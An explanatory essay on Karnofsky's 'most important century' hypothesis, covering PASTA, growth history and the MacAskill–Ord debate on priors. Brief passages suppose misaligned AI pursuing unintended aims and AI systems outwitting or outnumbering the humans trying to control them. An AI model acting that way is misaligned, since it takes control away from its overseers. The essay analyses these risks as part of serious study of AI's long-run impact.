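# Would transformative AI soon change the long-run future? The "most important century" hypothesis

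## What does the "most important century" hypothesis claim?

The "most important century" hypothesis is that people alive in the twenty-first century may be able to shape the whole long-run future, because AI that can do scientific research could make the world radically unfamiliar within decades. Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known version on his blog, in Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series*. The outline of the series, Karnofsky (2021), *"Most important century" series*, went up on June 30, 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them. He thinks the future he describes could go many ways and that people now have some chance of affecting which, but he takes no side on whether it would be good.

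Karnofsky makes "few-to-no claims to originality" for the series in his summary page, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*. The posts mostly condense long reports by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy: Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive, Tom Davidson on whether it could drive very fast economic growth, and David Roodman on the long-run pattern of growth. He also credits years of conversation with the researchers Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said he wrote the series because Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions based on the hypothesis, while the reasoning was confined to whiteboard sessions and stray documents that sceptics couldn't examine. The reports made the individual arguments public, but they were dense, and nobody had explained how the arguments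 fitted together.

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. He had previously been a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its own models. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario Amodei runs it. She read the earliest drafts of the series before he joined Anthropic.

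### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI able to bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's main candidate is a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement" (PASTA), meaning AI that can do everything needed to advance science and technology. PASTA could be a single system, but he expects many. Some would write papers or design experiments, others would judge whether a result is original or mistaken, and "manager" systems would assign the work. He thinks PASTA could be transformative even if it fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost.

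Digital people are hypothetical human-like minds that run on computers. Whoever controlled the computers could copy these minds, speed them up or reset them to an earlier state. Karnofsky uses digital people to illustrate where very fast technological progress might lead. The argument doesn't depend on them in particular, since he expects similar consequences from any technology that duplicates minds and gives extreme control over their surroundings.

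Claims about speed are usually stated as growth rates, but doubling times are easier to picture. A quantity that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The most developed economies have recently grown at about 2% a year, which doubles their output in about 35 years. Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, which doubles it in about 2.6 years or less. An economy that produces 100 units a year would produce 200 after 35 years of 2% growth, and about 970,000 after 35 years of 30% growth.

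### Two meanings of "most important"

Karnofsky gives the phrase two senses, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask the reader to believe.

On the more modest version, this is the century in which humans stop being "the main force in world events", and therefore their last chance to shape how that happens. In this handover, the leading role might pass to digital people or to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. If it passes to digital people, the earliest ones could matter enormously, because they would multiply and work faster than ordinary humans could follow, and their initial values and conditions might spread with them. The claim is about importance *for humans*. Karnofsky accepts that some much earlier century, when humans were starting to emerge, was the most important one for chimpanzees.

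The more ambitious sense concerns all intelligent life in the galaxy. In this sense, whatever comes after the handover founds highly stable civilisations that spread across the galaxy and last for billions of years with more or less fixed values. This requires lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. In a supplement on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case and says that most of the spirit of the hypothesis would survive without it. That seems right for the handover, but it can't be right for the founding of stable civilisations, because that claim is entirely about lock-in.

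### The 2021 probabilities

Karnofsky gave numerical estimates for when transformative AI would arrive, and said how far someone's estimates could differ from his before he would have trouble understanding their view.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's 2021 estimate | Range he found defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | more than 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

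Karnofsky relied mainly on Cotra's "biological anchors" method, which estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI model as large as the human brain on the hardest tasks humans do. He used it to bound the date rather than pinpoint it, and the results involve a lot of judgment. For instance, he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that feeling into a probability of 60 to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he accepted that so strange a claim carries some burden of proof.

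He put the chance of the handover at 50% or more, and of the founding at 25% or more, if something like PASTA arrives this century. Multiplying these minimums by the two-thirds chance that it arrives gives about 33% and 17%, close to the 15 to 30% chance he gave of this being the most important century "in one sense or another".

These numbers date from 2021, when by Karnofsky's account no AI model had reached 1% of the human brain's size, measured in computations. He does not appear to have published a revised set. He was still discussing the hypothesis in August 2025, on Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), and that autumn he talked at length about AGI and his work at Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In March 2025 Anthropic, his employer, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI",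 with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt that date. The forecast is Anthropic's and should not be taken as an update to Karnofsky's table.

### Four links

In the interview about the series, 80,000 Hours has Karnofsky reducing it to three claims. A stable civilisation spanning the galaxy could exist eventually; it could come far sooner than people imagine; and the AI that would bring it forward looks likely to arrive this century. For checking the argument it helps to cut up the middle claim, where most of the objections land. That gives a chain of four links:

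1. AI automates research.
2. Technology accelerates.
3. The physical and social world changes.
4. The new state lasts.

The economics is mostly in the second link, which Karnofsky explains with the Duplicator, an imaginary machine that copies people. In his example, 100 people make 100 units of goods in a year. Every 10 units pay for one extra copy, and the 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. So the next year 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. More output pays for more copies, the copies have more ideas, and the growth rate climbs until the spreadsheet can no longer display the numbers. When he has the population grow only exponentially instead, the same spreadsheet runs for about 1,000 years without trouble. The acceleration depends on more output leading to more minds. This no longer happens in today's rich societies, because richer people have not had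 more children. PASTA would restore the feedback, since more output would pay for more AI systems.

New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and Karnofsky notes that extra minds speed up progress only if their number grows faster than this difficulty.

The two meanings put different loads on the chain:

| Link | The handover | The founding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI automates research | needed | needed |
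| Technology accelerates | needed | needed |
| The physical and social world changes | needed, to the point where humans no longer direct events | needed |
| The new state lasts | needed only in that humans do not regain control | needed in full, for billions of years |

The bottom entry in the handover column is important because a "last chance" means that nobody gets another one. Even the modest meaning therefore assumes some permanence.

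The third link can hold in two ways. Firms, hospitals, armies and governments might adopt the new technology and reorganise around it. Or AI systems with aims of their own might outwit or outnumber the humans trying to control them, which would not require anyone to adopt anything. Slow adoption is an objection to the first route, but much less obviously to the second. The second route needs its own argument that AI would have such aims and could act on them.

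Karnofsky wrote supplements on two weak points, one at each end of the chain. The first is how complete the automation has to be before the consequences follow, and the second is lock-in. He wrote no supplement on how long societies take to absorb new technology, which is what the main objection to the hypothesis concerns.

### A definition that can assume its conclusion

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky introduces transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". This defines the technology by its effects, so the claim that transformative AI would bring radical change is partly true by definition.

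If AI did all the work of research and the economy kept growing at 2% a year, that AI would not be transformative under this definition, so the case that ought to refute the statement doesn't count against it. Doubts about the second and third links become doubts about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who thinks societies absorb technology slowly has to say that transformative AI is far off, even if they expect the machines themselves next year. A forecast of two thirds by 2100 is therefore about society as well as computers, though it appears to be only about computers.

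Defining transformative AI as AI *able* to bring about such a change helps only a little. A system could then qualify even if its ability were never used, but to decide whether it has that ability, we would still have to settle the same dispute about effects.

It is better to define the AI by what it can do, as PASTA mostly does. The claim that PASTA would bring radical change could turn out to be false. Some of the old problem remains because Karnofsky's definition covers the human activities needed to "speed up" science, so it is safest to read PASTA as a list of tasks: reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, checking the results, and turning them into something a factory can make.

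"Carrying them out" is the ambiguous item on that list. If PASTA includes hands-on laboratory work, it needs very capable robots and probably arrives later, but a rapid acceleration afterwards is more plausible. If it covers only the work researchers do at a computer, it arrives sooner, but laboratory work may become the bottleneck. Either definition is fine, but it would be inconsistent to combine the weaker system's arrival date with the stronger system's consequences.

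### "Soon after" and "this century"

The hypothesis also combines the claim that radical change would come soon after transformative AI with the claim that this change would come before 2100, though either could be true without the other.

If PASTA arrives in 2040 and its effects take fifty years to work through the economy, the change is complete by 2090, which is this century but hardly soon after PASTA. If PASTA arrives in 2095 and the world is unrecognisable ten years later, the change comes soon after PASTA but isn't complete until next century. Evidence that technologies spread slowly therefore counts much more against "soon after" than against "this century", unless transformative AI is itself a long way off. Evidence that AI research is harder than it looks suggests that PASTA will arrive later, but doesn't show how quickly the world would change afterwards.

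Karnofsky believes both claims. He told 80,000 Hours that, with the right kind of automation, the technological progress we might expect over the next 100,000 years could take ten years, or one. The practical advice depends particularly on the claim about speed. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said that much of the case for planning in advance relies on the theory that things could move a lot faster than anyone expects. If the change took most of a century, people could do much of the planning along the way.

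### Is the claim too vague to test?

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, have complained about the phrase "most important century". One commenter, replying to *Why this isn't the most important century*, called "most important" quite vague and proposed that everyone stop using it.

Calling one century the most important requires a way to compare it with the others, and Karnofsky offers none. His two senses of the phrase describe what might happen in this century, and he leaves the reader to agree that nothing could outrank it. He also mixes the definition with the argument, since the handover is both what "most important" means and the reason for thinking the phrase applies. The headline claim, that this *could* be the most important century, is similarly loose. It is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand, and the figure of 15 to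 30% appears only later. A reader can therefore accept the loose claim while rejecting every precise version of it.

Karnofsky himself points out that the comparison gets even harder if change keeps accelerating. A digital person living in 2080 might say that theirs was the most important decade, and that person's successors might say the same of a single day. Karnofsky thinks they could all be right.

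He replies that he chose the phrase as a wake-up call. If the picture is correct but the title turns out wrong, perhaps because something more remarkable happens five billion years from now, he would still consider the general idea "importantly right". He wants people to notice that something like PASTA may arrive this century and that hardly anyone is preparing for it.

This reply is reasonable as a guide to action, since hardly any decision made today depends on whether this century ranks first or fourth. But it means that evidence can no longer count against the title's claim. If events can falsify the hypothesis at all, they will do so at one of the four links, where we can at least describe what failure would look like. For example, AI might do the research without speeding up discovery, or it might produce a flood of discoveries that change little outside the laboratory.

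## Does the history of economic growth show that our era is unusual?

Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that we live in a strange time whatever we believe about the future. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading through our galaxy. If one from Earth eventually does, it would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, a figure Karnofsky considers a large overestimate. The settlements might then last for tens of billions of years. Everyone alive today would have lived just before this expansion started.

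The starting date hardly matters to this argument. Someone might expect the necessary technology to take 500 years, or 100,000 if they think today's civilisations will crumble and others will rise and fall first. Even 100,000 years is less than 0.001% of the universe's age, and on Karnofsky's chart of galactic history the gap between that view and his own is narrower than a pixel.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to hold that nothing from Earth will ever spread through the galaxy. Perhaps settling other planets is impossible, or nobody will want to, or humanity will die out first. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%, but he would find it odd to call them overwhelmingly likely, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology and the choices of distant descendants. He thinks the best explanation for the empty galaxy is that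 intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that the least likely steps toward spreading through the galaxy are already behind us. He would change his mind substantially if astronomers found intelligent life elsewhere, since whatever had kept those beings from spreading would probably stop us too.

I find no fault with the arithmetic, but it doesn't single out this century.

The argument treats all thousand centuries in a 100,000-year period alike. Karnofsky concedes that the slower view has less urgency for our generation. A hunter 30,000 years ago also lived near the start but had no way to affect who would settle the galaxy, so being early is not the same as being influential. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he gets from "eventually" to "soon" by relying on the fact that growth has accelerated for much of our history.

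### The atoms calculation

Output in rich countries grows by about 2% a year. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* adapts a calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias to show that this can't last. After 8,200 years at that rate, output would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Nobody could get beyond the Milky Way in that time without travelling far faster than light, and a high-end estimate for the number of atoms in the galaxy is 5.4 × 10^69, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

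An obvious reply is that value doesn't have to come from more material, since people might keep making better music, medicine and software out of the same atoms. Karnofsky says he can imagine a technology that supports several present-day civilisations per atom, but it would require a far more radical transformation than any in history. He expanded on this for unconvinced readers in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*.

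The same reasoning gives a much earlier limit for energy use. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it will match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. On Earth, the waste heat alone would boil water at the surface in a little over 400 years, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, which concludes that physical growth must end within a century or two.

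Karnofsky infers that one of three things will happen:

- **Stagnation:** growth fades as ideas and resources run out.
- **Explosion:** growth speeds up until it meets the limits. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most about 20.
- **Collapse:** a catastrophe ends growth or kills everyone.

The calculation gives the longest time that 2% growth could continue, but little indication of when growth will change. Growth might fade so gradually over those millennia that no single century stands out. If it fell to 1%, the same limit would be more than 16,000 years away. Karnofsky concludes from this step only that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. The energy version brings the limit closer, but by itself it points towards a slowdown. Only the record of past acceleration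 suggests that growth might speed up first.

### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Most of the numbers in that record come from two sources. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assembled estimates of world population going back a million years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) did the same for world output since 10,000 BC. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so population growth is a fair stand-in for economic growth before then.

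| Period | Average yearly growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% (population) | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% (population) | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% (population) | about 950 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | about 3.7% (output) | 19 years |

Growth at a constant rate is exponential and never reaches infinity. In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. If *Y* is output and *g* its growth rate, then *g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*, where *s* and *B* are constants. With *B* at zero, growth is exponential. With *B* at 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. For any *B* above zero, output reaches infinity in a finite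 time, equal to 1 / (*B* × *g*), where *g* is the current growth rate.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that, under the formula, population would double about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993, but the predicted day has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

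Kremer offered a reason why population might have followed such a curve. Once someone invents something, any number of people can use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population therefore makes faster technological progress. For most of history, better technology then allowed more people to survive. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If that relationship had held from 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people, population would have become infinite in about 36 years, again around 2026. Kremer knew the relationship implied this and thought falling birth rates would prevent it.

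He also had a test that didn't depend on the curve. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. By 1500 the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to size, the four surviving regions would rank in this order only one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and they differed in much besides size.

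Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Because events like the Black Death make growth depart from any smooth curve, he added random shocks that carry forward into later growth, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median simulation, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Starting from 10,000 BC, the median date is 1527, which indicates how imprecise the model's timing is over long periods.

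Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new inventions take time to adopt. That delay alone rules out infinity but still allows enormous growth. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. Standard growth models avoid both outcomes largely because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Once output can fund more research, the models become unstable. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign of this instability, which supports Karnofsky's three possibilities better than any particular date.

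### Was there a long acceleration, or one big jump?

The data for early history are very poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Researchers often estimate populations before farming by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers, so the estimates rise whenever people settle a new continent, even if technology does not improve.

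Small corrections to early population estimates can change the conclusion. Kremer's table puts the world's population at 170 million in AD 1. If the true figure was 50% higher, growth slowed over the next 1,500 years instead of speeding up. Kremer anticipated such objections, arguing that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found, and that the historians behind his main data set had no reason to invent a smooth acceleration because they thought in terms of sudden advances followed by plateaus. This is a decent defence against the charge of bias, but it doesn't make up for information missing from the sources.

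Garfinkel's rival explanation is that growth rates rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, with no long hyperbolic trend leading up to it. He considers this at least as consistent with the evidence. DeLong (2017) expresses a similar idea in its title, *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. Roodman's results lend it some support. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his model's predictions from earlier data, which suggests that the nineteenth century departed from the earlier growth pattern.

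In a long reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the data between AD 1 and 1500 may be worthless for this purpose. He thought discarding it would remove only one piece of the evidence for continuous acceleration. A model with separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry fits the period after 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better. That period has the best data, and growth kept accelerating through much of it.

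A recent reanalysis, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025), partly supports both sides. Using population figures from 10,000 BC to 2023, Yakovenko found that growth accelerated gently until about 1700, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and population moved to a steeper hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity in 2030. He attributes this change to industry and fossil fuels. So there was a break, as Garfinkel says, but growth then continued to accelerate instead of settling at a new steady rate. The earlier part of the curve still relies on the kind of estimates that Garfinkel distrusts.

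The jump theory also allows for explosive growth. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Roodman pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 described history as a series of jumps, concluded that another was likely within a century and might shorten the economy's doubling time to days or weeks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites Hanson's work in support of explosive growth. But the predicted size of the next jump depends heavily on which past jumps we count. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that the second and third industrial revolutions, from about 1870 and 1970, each roughly doubled the growth rate. Another doubling would raise growth from 2 or 3% to perhaps 5%, far below 30%. There are too few past jumps to put much confidence in either forecast.

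### Why did the acceleration stop?

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. On Kremer's line, a world of 8 billion people should be growing by about 4% a year. Researchers agree that population has left the hyperbolic curve but disagree about when. Yakovenko puts the departure around 2000, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the clear divergence to the late 1970s. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, not because of famine or war. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

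Output has stopped accelerating as well. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 but only about 3.5% after it had doubled three times. With Roodman's estimate of *B*, about 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. A smooth curve with that exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but growth has averaged 3.7% since 2000. Roodman also reports that all four of his data points since 1990 are low relative to his model.

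World figures include countries that are catching up by adopting existing technology. The most developed economies, known as the frontier, are a better guide to the effect of new inventions, and their growth has been even steadier. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that income per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of these inventions lifted frontier growth much above 3% for long. In the United States, total output grew by 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020, and by only about 2% a year over the last five of those years. Anyone who expects 30% growth because AI is a very important invention has to explain why earlier very important inventions did not have a similar effect.

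Davidson argues that the feedback in Karnofsky's Duplicator example operated for most of the last 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, until the demographic transition broke the loop. Electricity and computers made people more productive but didn't restore it, so under this theory growth at the frontier should be steady. The theory accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady 3% growth that followed, which the hyperbolic curve alone can't do. However, it was developed after the slowdown, so it fits past growth but has not yet predicted anything.

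In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky calls the past a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth and says he is far from confident. Roodman thinks the slowdown in growth could be permanent. He thinks it could also be a pause of a century or so, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

The uncertainty is mostly about the shape of the growth curve before 1700. Nobody in this debate disputes that growth was below 0.1% a year for nearly all of history and is now 2 or 3%, so the last few centuries are unusual on any of these accounts. Whether this century will differ from the last depends on whether something can replace the extra people. Growth models that treat AI as a worker are an attempt to answer that question.

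## How likely is it, before any evidence about AI, that this century matters most?

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In 1984 he had made a similar claim about the next few centuries. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that if Earth has the only intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the universe's history. His reason was that people now could either begin a civilisation that spans the galaxy or end the only chance of one. In print, Parfit made the claim while discussing other subjects and never argued for it at length.

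In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) stated the claim precisely and concluded that it was probably false. William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He knows of two views of history that might lead someone to agree with Parfit. In one, the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will fall if we get through the next few centuries. In the other, a new technology, most likely AI, will soon allow whoever is alive to set civilisation's values permanently.

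### Influence, and whether to spend or save

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. On this measure, the hinge of history hypothesis is that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. Suppose an altruist cares about people equally whenever they live, and thinks civilisation could last for billions of years. Waiting two centuries would lose almost none of that future. Over that time, money invested at a real return of 5% would grow about 17,000-fold. If the return were one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy would also grow sevenfold. Saving therefore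 looks better, unless today's opportunities are so good that even a much richer successor could not match them. MacAskill also counts time spent recruiting more altruists as a kind of investment.

On this definition, influence depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential. His hypothesis therefore differs from Karnofsky's. If humans hand over control of events to AI this century and nobody can tell how to make that go better, the century could be the most important one in Karnofsky's sense without being influential in MacAskill's.

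### A random person in a very long history

MacAskill's main argument uses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption: before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If *m* of *n* people have some property, your starting probability (or prior) of being one of them is *m*/*n*. For example, a random resident of Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its 100 funniest people.

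If people settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with a population like Earth's, there might be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is 10^6 / 10^24, or one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million.

We can reasonably believe something even if its prior is tiny. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is like the perfect order, because bad reasoning is an obvious alternative explanation for it. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. He quotes Li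 Si, an adviser in ancient China, who told his ruler that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about future technology could have a Bayes factor a hundred thousand times the decisive level.

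*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), an earlier version, has a more useful way to limit how far evidence can raise the prior. Suppose people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it. People also saw such signs at other times, such as during the Reformation and the world wars. If at least one century in a hundred looks like the hinge to those living in it, the signs have a Bayes factor of at most 100. They would then raise a prior of one in 100,000 to at most about one in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate in 2019, after allowing for the ways in which our time is unusual, was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it "very made-up".

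### Will later people have more influence?

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that influence has grown over time, mostly because knowledge has grown, and that we should expect both to keep growing.

People in later centuries will probably be able to spend altruistic money better than we can, because we still have large gaps in our scientific and moral understanding. A well-educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. This person would have known nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, could have done nothing about them, and would have held moral views about women, slavery and heretics that we now find appalling. MacAskill would much rather this person had passed their money on to us. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of altruists in 1920 or 1970. Scientists developed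 the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began serious work on the ethics of creating future people only after Parfit's 1984 book.

One commenter on the 2019 post objected that an altruist's influence could fall even as knowledge rises. Alan Turing and other computing pioneers discussed the dangers of AI, and people in the early twentieth century worried about engineered plagues. Few others were working on these problems then, so one extra person could have founded a whole field, which would do far more good than making a mature field 1% bigger. If everyone in the future knows what matters and works on it, an extra altruist will make little difference.

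In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, criticizes the definition of influence on which the trend depends. He finds it odd to say that later people have more influence, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill can say it only because he leaves investment out of his measure, and he never makes clear what counts as investment. Recruiting altruists does, but shaping the values of people in 1600 apparently counts as direct spending. If investing instead had its natural meaning of using resources for the sake of the distant future, everything an altruist with that aim wants to do would be investment, and there would be no choice between investing and spending directly.

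Even with a clear definition, the trend might not favour saving. Suppose the good someone could do by investing has also risen over the centuries, and has always equalled the good they could do by spending. Direct spending would have become more effective every century, as MacAskill says, but nobody would ever have had a reason to prefer saving. The decision depends on the difference between the two, which he does not measure for any past period. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the inductive argument, because MacAskill's conclusion would not follow even if his history is right.

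### How long a future should the prior assume?

Mogensen also argues that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought this period was decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's hypothesis includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live. If we knew that, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would know that humanity wasn't going to die out.

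An easy fix is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This allows for a serious risk of early extinction, but it also changes the prior. If *N* is the number of centuries from now until the end of civilisation, the self-sampling assumption gives this century a 1/*N* chance of being the most influential of them. When *N* is uncertain, the right prior is the expected value of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the expected value of *N*.

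The two can differ enormously. Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 100 or 10 million:

- **Expected value of 1/*N*:** ½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/10,000,000, which is about 0.5%.
- **1 divided by the expected value of *N*:** 1/5,000,050, which is about 0.00002%.

The correct figure is about 25,000 times larger. Mogensen's own example uses people instead of centuries. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

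However, nearly all of the 0.5% comes from the possibility that civilisation lasts only 100 centuries. If we learned that it would last 10 million centuries, the chance would fall to one in 10 million. In a correction to his 2019 post, MacAskill said he had meant a prior for a given length of future. He added that the claim worth discussing is that this is the most influential century *and* that a vast future follows. Mogensen's arithmetic doesn't make that combined claim any more likely.

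The possibility of a short future helps Parfit's case, because if civilisation ends after 100 centuries, the cause may be a disaster that somebody could have prevented. The self-sampling calculation treats the length of the future as fixed before anyone acts, but Parfit argued that what people do now may determine it.

### Should the prior favour early centuries?

In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the prior should decline over time. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values would rule out any later decisive event, so earlier centuries are more likely to contain one.

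To put a number on this, Ord used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in *n* periods and we know nothing else about its frequency, the chance of it happening in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly one in 2,000 for this one. Ord prefers to count lives, since so few people lived in most of those centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which raises the figure to about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule he favors.

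MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. For example, the first person would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were going to follow. The rule's answer also depends on whether we start counting at the origin of our species, of mammals or of civilisation. Ord said that he would use the rule only where one event prevents later ones, which answers the example about strength. He admitted a different problem. Under the simplest version of his rule, there was only about a one in 2,000 chance of getting this far without the event.

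Ord and MacAskill were also estimating different things. Ord's 5% is the chance that something decisive happens this century. MacAskill wants the chance that *we* are unusually able to do good, which could be low even if something decisive is about to happen. He accepted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he would rather treat this as evidence than build it into the prior. These arguments probably can't settle the exact size of the prior. But if reasonable priors range from 5% to one in a million trillion, nobody can dismiss the hypothesis using the prior alone.

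### What do the visible facts add?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says an argument like MacAskill's was close to his biggest source of hesitation. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any given century is the most important one is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million.

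Karnofsky answers that this century isn't drawn at random. He points out that we live near the start of any galactic future, and that civilisation took only 10,000 years to get from its first settlements to computers and space probes. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect the launch of a stable galactic civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 100. Either way, each century has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important for that launch. Karnofsky accepts that this is still about 100 times too low to support his estimate of 15 to 30%.

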